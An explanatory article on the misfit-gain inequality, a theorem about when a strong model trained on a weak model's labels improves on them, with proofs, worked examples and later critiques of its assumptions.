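# The misfit-gain inequality: when a strong model trained on weak labels improves by at least its disagreement with them

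## The setting: a strong model trained on a weak model's labels

The misfit-gain inequality is a theorem in machine learning about a model that learns a task from the answers of a less capable model. It gives conditions under which the learner becomes better than its teacher, and a minimum size for the improvement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved the theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) to explain an experimental finding from the previous year, called weak-to-strong generalization, in which large language models trained only on a small model's answers became more accurate than the small model. The theorem covers tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the squared difference from the correct number.

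### The procedure and the first results

Researchers take a small pretrained model, one that has already learned general patterns from a large body of data, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task that come with correct answers, or labels. This small model is the weak supervisor. It predicts labels for new inputs, and the researchers then fine-tune a larger pretrained model on those inputs, with the predictions as its only labels. The resulting model is the student. The inputs have to be new because the weak supervisor might reproduce memorised answers on its own training examples. The student would then learn from better labels than the weak supervisor can normally supply.

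Developers steer language models largely through human ratings of their output, which works as long as people can tell good output from bad. If a model writes a million lines of intricate code, its raters may be unable to tell whether the code is safe to run. No broadly superhuman system was available for studying this problem, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, devised a substitute experiment at OpenAI. They put a weak model in the place of the human and tested how much of a stronger model's ability its labels could bring out.

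The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets recast as yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles, and on a dataset of human preferences between ChatGPT replies. Each strong model's score after fine-tuning on correct labels served as a ceiling. The "performance gap recovered" is the share of the distance from the weak supervisor's score to this ceiling that the student covers. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half the gap. In chess, the share ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to above 40 per cent when the two models were close in size. On the ChatGPT preferences, it was usually about 10 per cent.

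Researchers still use this procedure as a test bed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) paired a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a weak teacher of half a billion parameters. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap in a week, and a group of Claude agents reached 97 per cent after five more days. However, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results did not carry over to production.

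The most important measurement for the theorem in the 2023 work is how often student and supervisor gave the same answer on test inputs. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less often, and that the trend was strongest on the inputs where the supervisor was wrong. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions reduced agreement further. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it also raised the median recovered share from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. Charikar and colleagues take these results to show that improvement scales with disagreement, and they present their theorem as the exact form of the relation. The chess puzzles fit that interpretation less well, because agreement also fell as the students grew, but with the smallest supervisors accuracy stayed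 roughly flat, so the additional disagreement brought little improvement.

### Strong as "has better features"

To define "strong", Charikar and colleagues split a model into a representation and a head. The representation is the list of numbers, or features, that the pretrained network computes for an input. The head is a simple function, usually a weighted sum, that turns those features into an answer. In the theorem, training on weak labels changes only the student's head. People often fine-tune networks this way in practice, but Burns and colleagues adjusted the whole network in their main experiments. They also repeated the procedure with frozen features and found qualitatively similar behaviour.

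In one of those frozen-feature experiments, the weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that gets 56.6 per cent of ImageNet test pictures right. The strong representation came from DINO, a vision model pretrained without class labels. A linear head trained on the DINO features reached 74.9 per cent accuracy with correct labels and 64.2 per cent with AlexNet's labels, which is 7.6 points higher than AlexNet's own accuracy.

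On this view, a strong model has better features for the task. Charikar and colleagues compare it to a person who speaks Spanish and French and starts learning Italian. The learner already has much of what they need and mainly has to learn to select and combine it. A model's size is only a proxy for the quality of its features. In one of their simulations, after they sharply cut the pretraining data, the two-layer network learned a better representation than the eight-layer one, so the smaller model was the "strong" one. Other accounts of the phenomenon attribute the student's advantage to something else or don't assume one. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) asks whether a student can still outperform its teacher when the two have the same capacity.

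Once the representation is fixed, the student can only learn functions that some choice of head produces. The set of these functions is the student class, V. The theorem requires V to be convex, meaning that every weighted average of two functions in V is also in V. Linear heads satisfy this because averaging the outputs of two heads gives the same result as averaging their weights, and the averaged weights define another permissible head. The set of functions that output only 0 or 1 is not convex, because averaging the constant functions 0 and 1 gives the constant function 1/2, which is not in the set. The individual functions in V don't have to be convex.

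### Error, gain and misfit

Write t for the target, the true function that both models are meant to learn, w for the weak supervisor and s for the student. Each takes an input x and returns a number. The squared distance between two functions f and g is the average, over the distribution of inputs, of the squared difference between their outputs:

d(f, g) = E[(f(x) − g(x))²]

where E[·] stands for the average over inputs. The other quantities follow from it.

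- The weak error is E_w = d(w, t), and the student error is E_s = d(s, t).
- The gain is G = E_w − E_s, which is positive when the student is better than the weak supervisor and negative when it is worse.
- The misfit is M = d(s, w), the squared distance between the student and the weak supervisor.
- The approximation error ε is the squared distance from t to the nearest member of V.

Misfit is measured on fresh inputs. It differs from the training loss because a flexible student can match every label in its training set and still disagree with the weak supervisor on other inputs. Anyone with both models can estimate M without knowing the correct answers, whereas estimating E_w or E_s requires them, and they are scarce when people supervise systems more capable than themselves. A guaranteed link from M to G would therefore be useful.

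When ε is zero, the target lies in V and the problem is called realizable, which means some head on the student's features would get every answer right. Real tasks are seldom realizable. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that linear heads on frozen features averaged 72 per cent accuracy even with correct labels, compared with 82 per cent for fine-tuning the whole network.

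For example, suppose there are four equally likely inputs, and the student's representation gives inputs 1 and 2 the same features, and inputs 3 and 4 the same features. Whatever its head, the student must return one number for the first pair and one for the second. V is the set of all such functions, and it is convex. Let the target be 2 on the first pair and 6 on the second, which is in V, and suppose the weak supervisor outputs 1, 5, 6 and 8 on the four inputs. The member of V closest to the weak supervisor, called its projection onto V, takes the average within each pair, 3 and 7.

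| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Squared distance from t | Squared distance from w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target t | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Weak supervisor w | 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Student s (projection) | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Reversed student | −1 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 2.5 |

The weak error is (1 + 9 + 0 + 4)/4 = 3.5. The student is off by 1 on every input, so its error is 1 and the gain is 2.5. The misfit is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4, also 2.5. The gain is an average, like every quantity in the theorem, and the student has not improved at every input. On input 3 the weak supervisor was exactly right and the student is off by 1, but the large correction on input 2 more than makes up for this.

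If the target were 2 on input 1 and 3 on input 2, no member of V could match it. The best member would output 2.5 on both inputs, and ε would be (0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.125.

### Why disagreement could help

The student is trained only to match the weak supervisor. If it did so perfectly, s would equal w, the misfit would be zero, and the student would repeat every mistake, so its gain would also be zero. It therefore has to disagree with some of its labels to improve on them. Burns and colleagues came close to producing perfect imitation by appending the weak supervisor's label to each prompt, which made copying trivial. The average recovered share fell from around 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

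However, disagreement alone does not guarantee improvement. The function in the last row of the table differs from the weak supervisor by the same amount as the student on each input, but in the opposite direction. Its misfit is also 2.5, but its error is 11, more than three times the weak supervisor's. So an account of weak-to-strong generalization has to explain why a student whose training pushes it towards w departs from w at all, and why it departs in the direction of t.

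Burns and colleagues reasoned that with unlimited data, plain fitting of weak labels should end in perfect imitation. That holds only if the student can represent the weak supervisor. In the four-input case, the student cannot copy the labels 1 and 5 however much data it gets, because its features do not separate the two inputs. The closest it can get is to predict the labels' average for both. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), an online forum post with the same title as the OpenAI paper, uses the analogy of a pupil who has a textbook full of typos but considers only grammatical sentences. The pupil cannot learn the typos and ends up much as if the book had been corrected.

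How much a strong student improves on its weak supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes in the labels, not only on how many there are. Burns and colleagues tested this on a science-question dataset, using features from a mid-sized model. In one version, the weak supervisors were linear classifiers on a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce their errors exactly, and it hardly improved on them. In the other, random flips brought the labels to the same accuracy, and the student did substantially better than its labels. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) reports that a fine-tuned strong language model's accuracy is limited by the weak model's, because the strong model learns to copy the weak model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues also warn that the analogy with human supervision may be imperfect, because future systems pretrained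 extensively on human text may be far better at predicting human errors than today's large models are at predicting those of small ones.

Against this background the theorem makes a strong claim. If V is convex and contains t, and if training delivers the projection of w onto V, then

G ≥ M, or equivalently E_s ≤ E_w − M.

Charikar and colleagues derive the inequality from a version of Pythagoras' theorem for convex sets, and they think it explains the improvement. They say misfit measures the erroneous knowledge that the student does not learn from its supervisor. Under these conditions misfit is always "in the correct direction", so a student like the one in the table's last row cannot arise. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, object that such results assume a convex class, and often a target inside it, but do not explain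 why improvement usually requires a larger student. On that view, the assumptions explain the improvement, and the inequality is a consequence of them.

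## The claim that improvement is at least the disagreement

The inequality is Theorem 1 in the paper by Charikar and colleagues, and its proof takes about a page. The theorem requires less than some earlier theories of students that outperform their teachers. In one of those theories, as Charikar and colleagues describe it, the student also had some correct labels. Another relied on a condition on the data called expansion and on an extra training term that rewarded consistent predictions. In Theorem 1, the student is trained only on the weak supervisor's labels, and only to reduce its squared error on them.

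### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has four assumptions.

- Outputs are real numbers, and the measure of error is the squared distance d.
- The student's representation stays fixed, and the set of heads it can choose from is convex.
- The target t is in V.
- The student s is the projection of the weak supervisor w onto V. This means the best fit over the whole distribution, which a finite training sample can only approximate.

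Under these conditions, G ≥ M. A second theorem in the same paper relaxes the last two assumptions but adds error terms.

The theorem places no condition on the weak supervisor, and the proof doesn't use the fact that it learned from correct labels. The supervisor could be a small network, a human rater or a table of random numbers, and it may lie inside or outside V. The target only has to match the output of some head on the student's features. Charikar and colleagues suppose that it comes from an ideal representation of the data, which may be quite unlike the student's. The theorem also places no condition on the size of either model or the shape of the input distribution, whereas several of the competing theories that Xu and colleagues survey assume Gaussian data.

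Theorem 1 implicitly assumes that a best fit exists. Suppose the weight on a feature could be any number below 1 but not 1 itself, and the weak labels called for a weight of 2. No candidate would be the best, because a slightly larger weight would always fit better. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, note that this problem disappears if the class is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. A closed convex class has exactly one member closest to w. Linear heads on a finite list of features always form a closed class, so the condition holds in the case that matters most in practice.

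### Splitting the gain into misfit and a cross term

At any input, the weak supervisor's error is the sum of its disagreement with the student and the student's own error:

w − t = (w − s) + (s − t).

Squaring both sides and averaging over the inputs gives

E_w = M + E_s + 2E[(w − s)(s − t)].

Subtracting E_s from both sides leaves

G = M + 2E[(w − s)(s − t)].

The last term is the cross term. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any three functions whose squares have finite averages, whether or not V is convex, contains t, or was used to produce s.

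At a single input, the product (w − s)(s − t) is positive if the student's answer s lies strictly between the weak label w and the target t, and negative if the student has moved past the target or away from it. In the four-input example from the previous section, the student's answers on inputs 2 and 4 lie between the weak label and the target, giving products of 2 and 1. On input 1 the student moves from the weak label of 1 past the target of 2 to 3, and the product is −2. On input 3 it moves away from a weak label that was already right, and the product is −1. The four products sum to zero, so the cross term is zero and the gain equals the misfit of 2.5. For the reversed student in the same table, the products are −6, −10, −1 and −3. Their average is −5, so the cross term is −10 and the gain is 2.5 − 10 = −7.5.

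The identity is also the law of cosines for a triangle with corners t, s and w, whose side lengths are the square roots of the squared distances. The law gives the side opposite s in terms of the other two sides and the angle at s, and the cross term is the part that depends on the angle. The cross term is zero if the angle is right, positive if it is obtuse and negative if it is acute. The theorem therefore follows if the angle at s is never acute.

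### Why the cross term cannot be negative

The theorem assumes that the set of heads is convex, but the proof needs V to be convex. This follows because every head receives the same fixed features. Taking a weighted average of two functions in V is therefore the same as averaging their heads with those weights, and the averaged head is also in the permitted set.

Now start at s and move part of the way towards t. For a number λ between 0 and 1, let

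s_λ = s + λ(t − s).

This function is a weighted average of s and t with weight λ on t. Both are in V, so s_λ is in V as well, and because s is the closest member of V to w, s_λ cannot be closer. Multiplying out its squared distance from w gives

d(s_λ, w) = M + λ · 2E[(w − s)(s − t)] + λ²E_s.

The left side is at least M. Subtracting M and dividing by λ gives

2E[(w − s)(s − t)] + λE_s ≥ 0.

This holds for every λ above zero. As λ shrinks towards zero, λE_s goes to zero and the cross term doesn't change, so the cross term is at least zero. Together with the identity, this proves that G ≥ M.

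The proof needs the step from s toward the target t to be arbitrarily small. At λ = 1 it compares the student with t itself, which gives only E_w ≥ M. The misfit cannot exceed the weak error, because t is one of the candidates and s fits the weak labels at least as well as t does. This alone does not show that the student has improved. A step halfway to the target gives G ≥ M − E_s/2, a step of one hundredth gives G ≥ M − E_s/100, and letting the step shrink to zero gives G ≥ M. A convex class contains candidates as close to s as the proof requires, but a class with gaps around s might not.

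The cross term is also the rate at which the student's squared error on the weak labels changes as the student begins to move from s towards t. If it were negative, a small move towards t would fit the weak labels better, and s would not have been the best fit. In the four-input example, the student's squared distance from the weak supervisor rises from 2.5 to 2.51 when the student moves a tenth of the way towards the target, to 2.75 halfway there, and to 3.5 at the target.

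Because t is in V and V is convex, the path from the student to t lies in V. The best-fit assumption then implies that no point on this path fits the supervisor's labels better than the student does. Without that assumption, the student can be worse than the supervisor even though V is convex and contains t. In the same example, a student that returned 4 on the first pair of inputs and 8 on the second would belong to V, but its error would be 4 against the supervisor's 3.5, with a misfit of 3.5 and a cross term of −4.

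### The Pythagorean inequality

Charikar and colleagues cite a version of Pythagoras' theorem from Elad Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) that is weaker than the one they prove. It states that projecting a point onto a convex set never takes it farther from any member of the set. This implies E_s ≤ E_w, so the student is at least as good as its supervisor, but it doesn't show how much better. Charikar and colleagues get a lower bound on the improvement by keeping the misfit in the calculation.

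The sign of the cross term also follows from the textbook's condition for a minimum. If a point minimises a convex function over a convex set, the function cannot initially decrease in any direction from that point into the set. When the function is the squared distance from w and the direction is towards t, this condition means that the cross term is at least zero.

The textbook proves its results for bounded sets of points with finitely many coordinates, whereas V is a set of functions over possibly infinitely many inputs. The results extend to this case. *A Unified Analysis Method for Online Optimization in Normed Vector Space* (2021) quotes the general version, from a 2011 text by Brezis, for any closed convex set in a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles that may have infinitely many dimensions. Functions whose squares have a finite average form such a space, with the square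 root of d as the distance. Mulgund and Pabbaraju take the full inequality, misfit included, as known, and point out that it also holds for Bregman divergences, a family of loss measures that includes squared distance. They use it to prove a similar result for classification. The guarantee evidently comes from projection onto a convex set, for which squared distance is the most familiar setting.

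Neither the proof nor the inequality uses anything about t except that it is in V. For any member g of V,

d(w, g) ≥ d(s, g) + d(s, w).

The student is therefore closer to every function in V than the weak supervisor is, by at least the misfit, so it has improved whichever one is the target. The same inequality implies that the best fit is unique. If a second member of V were as close to w as s is, substituting it for g would make its distance from s zero. When some of the student's features are redundant, different sets of weights may produce this same function, and the theorem applies whichever set training reaches.

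### Linear heads: the gain equals the misfit

Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the gain, so it allows the gain to be much larger than the misfit. Charikar and colleagues nevertheless summarise the theorem as an approximate equality between the two. For linear heads with no limit on their weights, the gain exactly equals the misfit.

The reason is that V then has no edge. It contains every weighted sum of the student's features, so if it contains s and t it also contains the functions on the line through them, beyond s as well as between the two. The student can take a small step away from t, to s − λ(t − s), and remain in V. That function cannot fit the weak labels better than s either, and repeating the argument with the direction reversed shows that the cross term is at most zero. Since it is also at least zero, it is zero, and

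G = M.

The triangle has a right angle at s, so the result is exactly Pythagoras' theorem. The angle is right because the student's disagreement with the weak supervisor is orthogonal to V, which means that its product with any function in V averages to zero. Least-squares regression has the same property: the residuals are uncorrelated with the variables in the regression.

The weak supervisor's error therefore splits into s − t, which is in V, and w − s, which is orthogonal to V. The student reproduces all of the first part, because its features can express it, and none of the second. E_s is the average square of the first part and M is the average square of the second. In the four-input example, the weak supervisor's errors are −1, 3, 0 and 2. The student's features can express only errors that are equal within each pair, so it keeps the pair averages, 1, 1, 1 and 1. It loses the remainder,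 −2, 2, −1 and 1, whose average square is the misfit of 2.5.

A larger example helps to separate the cases. Suppose each input consists of three independent numbers, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let e1, e2 and e3 be the functions that return the first, second and third number. These functions are orthonormal, meaning that the square of each averages 1 and the product of any two averages 0. The squared distance between two linear combinations of them is therefore the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients.

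Let the student's features be the first two numbers, so that V contains every combination of e1 and e2, and let the target be 2e1 + e2. The weak supervisor is 1.5e1 + e2 + e3, which gives the first number too little weight and includes the third, which is irrelevant to the target. Its error is 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. The closest function in V is 1.5e1 + e2, which matches the supervisor except for the e3 term. The student's error is therefore 0.25, and the misfit and the gain are both 1. The student drops the irrelevant number but keeps the supervisor's error on the first, because 1.5e1 is in V.

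With linear heads, the gain does not depend on the target either, as long as the target is in V. If the target were zero everywhere, the same supervisor would have an error of 4.25 and the same student 3.25.

### A supervisor that the student can copy

Suppose the weak supervisor were e1 + 1.5e2, with the class and the target as before. Its error is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, the same as the other supervisor's. But this function is in V, so the student reproduces it exactly. The misfit is zero, and the student's error is also 1.25.

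This holds for every convex class, with or without linear heads. If w is in V, then s = w, so M, the cross term and the gain are all zero. Conversely, if the gain is zero, then M is zero because the gain is at least M, so s and w agree on almost every input. Under the theorem's assumptions, the student is therefore never worse than its supervisor, and it is strictly better exactly when the supervisor computes something the student cannot.

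In this theorem, a student that can represent more functions can gain less. A student whose class contained every function would copy any supervisor and gain nothing, and so would a student with the same features and the same kind of head as its supervisor. This fits the science-question experiment of Burns and colleagues, in which the student barely improved on supervisors it could copy, although the theorem does not strictly apply to that task because it was classification.

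### A limit on the weights

The gain can exceed the misfit when V has a boundary and the weak supervisor lies beyond it. Limiting the size of a head's weights gives V a boundary and keeps it convex, because the average of two permitted sets of weights is also permitted.

Suppose the student has a single feature e1, whose weight must be between 0 and 1. The target t is zero everywhere, and the weak supervisor is 2e1 + e2, so the supervisor's error is 2² + 1² = 5. The student cannot express e2, and the closest it can come to a weight of 2 is 1, so s = e1 and its error is 1. The gain is 4. The misfit is 1² + 1² = 2, and the cross term accounts for the other 2. The angle at s in the triangle is 135 degrees. The argument for equality fails here because the student cannot take a small step away from t, which would need a weight above 1.

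Without the limit, the student would copy the weight of 2. Its error would be 4, and the gain and the misfit would both be 1. The table lists the four cases.

| Student class V | Target t | Weak supervisor w | Student s | E_w | E_s | M | Cross term | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of e1 and e2 | 2e1 + e2 | 1.5e1 + e2 + e3 | 1.5e1 + e2 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Combinations of e1 and e2 | 2e1 + e2 | e1 + 1.5e2 | e1 + 1.5e2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
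| Multiples of e1 from 0 to 1 | 0 | 2e1 + e2 | e1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All multiples of e1 | 0 | 2e1 + e2 | 2e1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The extra gain comes from squaring. Suppose that the weak supervisor's coefficient on some function is off by p, and that the student's is off in the same direction by a smaller amount q. The squared error falls by

p² − q² = (p − q)² + 2q(p − q).

When the student reduces part of the error from p to q, the squared error falls by p² − q² = (p − q)² + 2q(p − q). The misfit includes only the first term. With p = 2 and q = 1, for example, the squared error falls by 3 but the misfit is 1. The cross term 2q(p − q) is zero if the student removes the error completely or copies it completely. Unrestricted linear heads always do one or the other with each part of the error, so their gain equals their misfit. A class with a boundary can remove part of an error, so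 its gain can exceed its misfit.

Misfit can greatly underestimate the gain in such a class. If the weak supervisor in the limited case were 1.1e1, the student would again be e1. The misfit would be 0.1² = 0.01 and the gain 1.21 − 1 = 0.21, 21 times as much. The inequality still holds, but a developer who took the misfit as the size of the improvement would miss nearly all of it.

There is a ceiling as well. A general inequality about averages of products, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, limits the size of the cross term to twice the square root of M times E_s, so that under the theorem's assumptions

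M ≤ G ≤ M + 2√(M · E_s).

The upper limit contains the student's error, so unlike the lower limit, it cannot be computed from the two models alone. Xu and colleagues use the same kind of estimate to avoid assuming that V is convex or contains t. They average over the randomness in training both models as well as over the inputs, and get an identity of the same form. They then bound the size of the cross term, whereas Theorem 1 establishes its sign. They note that for convex classes the sign is known and their result reduces to the 2024 theorem.

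### Misfit as error that the student does not learn

Charikar and colleagues interpret misfit as erroneous knowledge, which is correct for unrestricted linear heads. The target t is in V, so any component of the weak supervisor orthogonal to V must be error, and the student differs from the supervisor by exactly that component. In the first row of the table, the student drops e3 because it has no feature for it, whether or not e3 is an error, so it would also drop e3 if the target depended on it. This is harmless only because t is assumed to be in V, and the calculation changes for a target outside V.

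Under this interpretation, one might look for weak models that disagree strongly with the student, a consequence that Charikar and colleagues call perhaps counterintuitive. They describe these as the models that best elicit what the student already knows. In the first two rows of the table, the two supervisors are equally inaccurate, and the one with the larger misfit produces the better student. The comparison is this simple only because their errors are equal. A supervisor can also have a large misfit because it is very inaccurate, and then its student may be bad too.

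Charikar and colleagues use the same reading to separate regression from classification. Burns and colleagues found a difference between random errors and errors the student could copy. Charikar and colleagues argue that this difference does not arise in their own setting, because any misfit there brings its full benefit. This is true once the misfit is known, but the kind of label error still matters with squared loss, as the example of the same two supervisors shows. For linear heads, it affects the gain only through the size of M.

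They also suggest that one student trained on several weak models might gain close to the sum of the separate misfits. They compare this to a superhuman system that learns from many people and discards the flaws of each. With linear heads, averaging the supervisors' labels does not achieve this gain. The student trained on the averaged labels is the average of the students trained on each supervisor alone, and those students already lack the supervisors' errors outside V. Adding supervisors can help only if their errors inside V cancel out, and misfit does not measure those errors.

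Under the assumptions, someone who has the two models and a supply of unlabelled inputs can certify a minimum improvement, and with linear heads can calculate the improvement itself. But this is an absolute amount, and they cannot tell from it how good the student is. If the supervisor in the first row gave the first number a weight of −8 instead of 1.5, the misfit and the gain would both still be 1, but the supervisor's error would be 101 and the student's 100.

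## The claim that the inequality leaves the improvement unexplained

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Xu and colleagues argue that the theorem assumes conditions that already favour the student, and gives no reason to expect that training a large model on weak labels will meet them. They do not dispute the proof.

Part of the complaint is about convexity. A classifier usually ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The average of two such classifiers generally does not have the same form, so the student class is not convex even when the head is linear. Mulgund and Pabbaraju concede that the class may not be convex in most practical cases. For classification they replace the single student with a weighted average of k models from its class, which leaves an error term that shrinks as k grows. With squared loss and linear heads on fixed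 features, V is convex, so this objection matters mainly for classification and for fine-tuning a whole network.

Xu and colleagues also object that later versions of the inequality leave their error term implicit. The general theorem of Mulgund and Pabbaraju covers students that are close to the best fit without reaching it. Under it, the shortfall stays within any chosen tolerance if the student is close enough to the best fit, but there is no formula for how close is enough. So a developer who knew how far training had stopped short of the best fit could not work out how much of the guarantee was left.

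A further, weaker objection is that these results average only over inputs and ignore how the student depends on the supervisor that trained it. Theorem 1 already includes this dependence, because it holds for each weak supervisor separately and defines the student as the best fit to that supervisor. Averaging the inequality over many pairs of models gives the same inequality for the averages. The dependence becomes useful only when the projection argument can't be used.

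The most serious objection is that assuming the target is in V does not explain why improvement usually requires a larger student. The objection is even stronger because, under the theorem's assumptions, extra capacity can only hurt a student with an unrestricted linear head.

### Two students, one with extra features

Suppose two students have unrestricted linear heads, and the larger one has all the features of the smaller one and some more. The smaller student's class V₁ then lies inside the larger student's class V₂. Both classes contain t, and both students learn from the same weak supervisor w. Write s₁ and s₂ for the students, M₁ and M₂ for their misfits, and E₁ and E₂ for their errors. For unrestricted linear heads the gain equals the misfit, so

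E_w = M₁ + E₁ = M₂ + E₂.

V₂ contains every candidate in V₁, so its best fit to the weak labels is at least as close, and M₂ ≤ M₁. It follows that E₁ ≤ E₂. The difference is easy to find. The function w − s₂ is orthogonal to V₂, and s₂ − s₁ is in V₂, so M₁ = M₂ + d(s₁, s₂) by Pythagoras, and therefore

E₂ = E₁ + d(s₁, s₂).

The larger student is worse by exactly the squared distance between the two students. They tie only if they are the same function.

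The previous section's example with orthonormal functions e1, e2 and e3 shows the effect. The target is again 2e1 + e2, and the weak supervisor is 1.5e1 + e2 + e3, with an error of 1.25.

| Student's features | Student | Misfit and gain | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2e1 + e2 only | 1.6e1 + 0.8e2 | 1.05 | 0.2 |
| e1 and e2 | 1.5e1 + e2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| e1, e2 and e3 | 1.5e1 + e2 + e3 | 0 | 1.25 |

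The first student could already express the target, so the added features only let the student express more of the supervisor's error. If that error has the same size on each of D orthonormal functions, a student whose class covers k of them keeps k/D of it, and doubling k doubles the student's error. In the extreme case, V contains only t. This class is convex, and its student is perfect whatever the labels are, but it has nothing to learn.

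The ranking can change if the heads have limited weights. Suppose the target is zero everywhere and the weak supervisor is e1 + e2. A student with the single feature e1 and a weight between 0 and 1 ends up at e1, with an error of 1. A second student also has e2, and its two weights cannot be negative or add up to more than 1. It ends up at 0.5e1 + 0.5e2, with an error of 0.5. Here the larger class gives the better student, even though its misfit is half as large. But this result depends on the particular limit and supervisor, so it does not give a general reason why larger students should do better.

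### The reply that strength is a matter of features

Charikar and colleagues can answer that the argument about nested classes varies the wrong thing. A larger pretrained network normally computes different features from a smaller one, rather than the same features plus a few others. If strength means having better features for the task, the strongest student in the table is the first, which has the fewest features.

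Their simulation with reduced pretraining data supports the distinction. The eight-layer student, which had learned the worse representation, was less accurate than its two-layer supervisor by about as much as the misfit.

A larger student can therefore help by bringing the target into V, or closer to it. The nested comparison cannot capture this benefit, because it assumes that both classes contain the target from the start. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the inequality for a loss based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They argue that it is reasonable to assume the target is in V for modern language models, because pretraining exposes these models to such a wide range of text, but they do not measure whether it is.

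The reply answers the objection about size but moves the question to pretraining. The student needs features that can express the target but not the supervisor's mistakes. The third student in the table has everything required for the target and still copies every error. The theorem does not explain why pretraining a larger network would produce the right features and leave out the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own work. They write that a fuller account will probably have to explain how pretraining shapes representations, and that existing theory does not analyze this quantitatively.

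### Averaging over the supervisors that could have produced a student

Xu and colleagues propose another condition for improvement, which does not involve the shape of V. For squared loss it follows from the gain identity, G = M + 2E[(w − s)(s − t)]. The supervisor depends on which labelled examples it saw, and both models depend on random choices during training, so repeating the procedure would give many different pairs of supervisor and student. The identity also holds on average over these pairs.

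Now fix one student s and consider all the supervisors that could have produced it, each with its probability. Let w̄(x) be their average prediction on input x. Xu and colleagues call w̄ the posterior mean teacher, because it is the average supervisor given the student that resulted. While s is fixed, only w varies in the cross term, and it enters linearly, so its average can take its place. The average cross term is therefore

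2E[(w̄ − s)(s − t)],

where E now averages over students as well as inputs. If the student equals w̄, this is zero for any target and any student class, and the average gain equals the average misfit. If it does not, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how negative the term can be. Let R be the average squared distance between s and w̄. Then

average G ≥ average M − 2√(R × average E_s).

This is their bound for squared loss, and it holds even if the student is not a projection.

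The second student in the table, with features e1 and e2, illustrates what R measures. Suppose half of all training runs produce the supervisor 1.5e1 + e2 + e3 and the other half 1.5e1 + e2 − e3. The student is 1.5e1 + e2 in both cases, the average of the two supervisors, so R is zero. The gain and the misfit are both 1. Now suppose every run produces the supervisor with +e3. Only one supervisor could then have led to this student, so w̄ is w and R is 1. The bound guarantees a gain of at least 1 − 2√(1 × 0.25) = 0, although the actual gain is still 1, as Theorem 1 shows. The bound is weaker because it assumes nothing about the target. A term that appears in every supervisor might be part of the truth, and dropping it would then be a mistake.

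The average misfit also splits into two parts, R and the variance of the supervisors around w̄, so the gain equals this variance when R is zero. The average of w̄ over all students is the average supervisor, so a student that always equals w̄ has the same average prediction as its supervisors. It keeps their bias, the error that remains after averaging over training runs, and removes only some of the error that varies from run to run. In Theorem 1, by contrast, the student removes all errors that its features cannot express, including those that other supervisors share.

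Xu and colleagues accept two limitations in exchange for weaker assumptions. First, their guarantee is for the average over supervisors, so an individual student may be worse than the supervisor that trained it. Suppose half the training runs give a supervisor that is exactly right, half give one that is too high by 2 on every input, and the student always ends up too high by 1. The student equals the average supervisor, and the average gain and misfit are both 1. But the student with the perfect supervisor has a gain of −1, while the other has a gain of 3. Second, as they say, w̄ is generally impossible to compute in practice. Someone with one supervisor and one student can measure their misfit but not R.

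### A very large student with few labels

To show that a student can come close to w̄, Xu and colleagues analyse a linear example. An input consists of d independent normally distributed numbers, each with variance 1/d. The supervisor is a weighted sum of these numbers, and its weights are random, with variance B around fixed means. The student has a fixed layer of random linear features and trains only the weights on top. It trains them on n labels from the supervisor by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

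They then let d grow without limit. The number of labels stays a fixed share γ < 1 of d, and the number of student features grows faster than d. They also require the sum of the squared mean weights to stay below a constant. As d grows, the average misfit approaches B(1 − γ) and R approaches zero, so the average gain also approaches B(1 − γ).

The labels reveal the supervisor's weights along only n of the d directions. A student with a huge number of random features treats all directions alike, and the penalty has almost no effect on it, so it reproduces the supervisor along those n directions and predicts zero along the others. The supervisors that agree with the student along the n directions differ widely along the others, where they average to almost zero. The student's prediction of zero there is therefore very close to w̄.

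The mechanism in Theorem 1 is different. There, the student improves only because it has too few labels to copy the supervisor completely. It has more features than the inputs have coordinates, so it can express any linear function, including the supervisor. Projecting the supervisor onto the student's class over the full distribution would therefore give a perfect copy with no gain. In the limit formula, the gain falls to zero as γ approaches 1.

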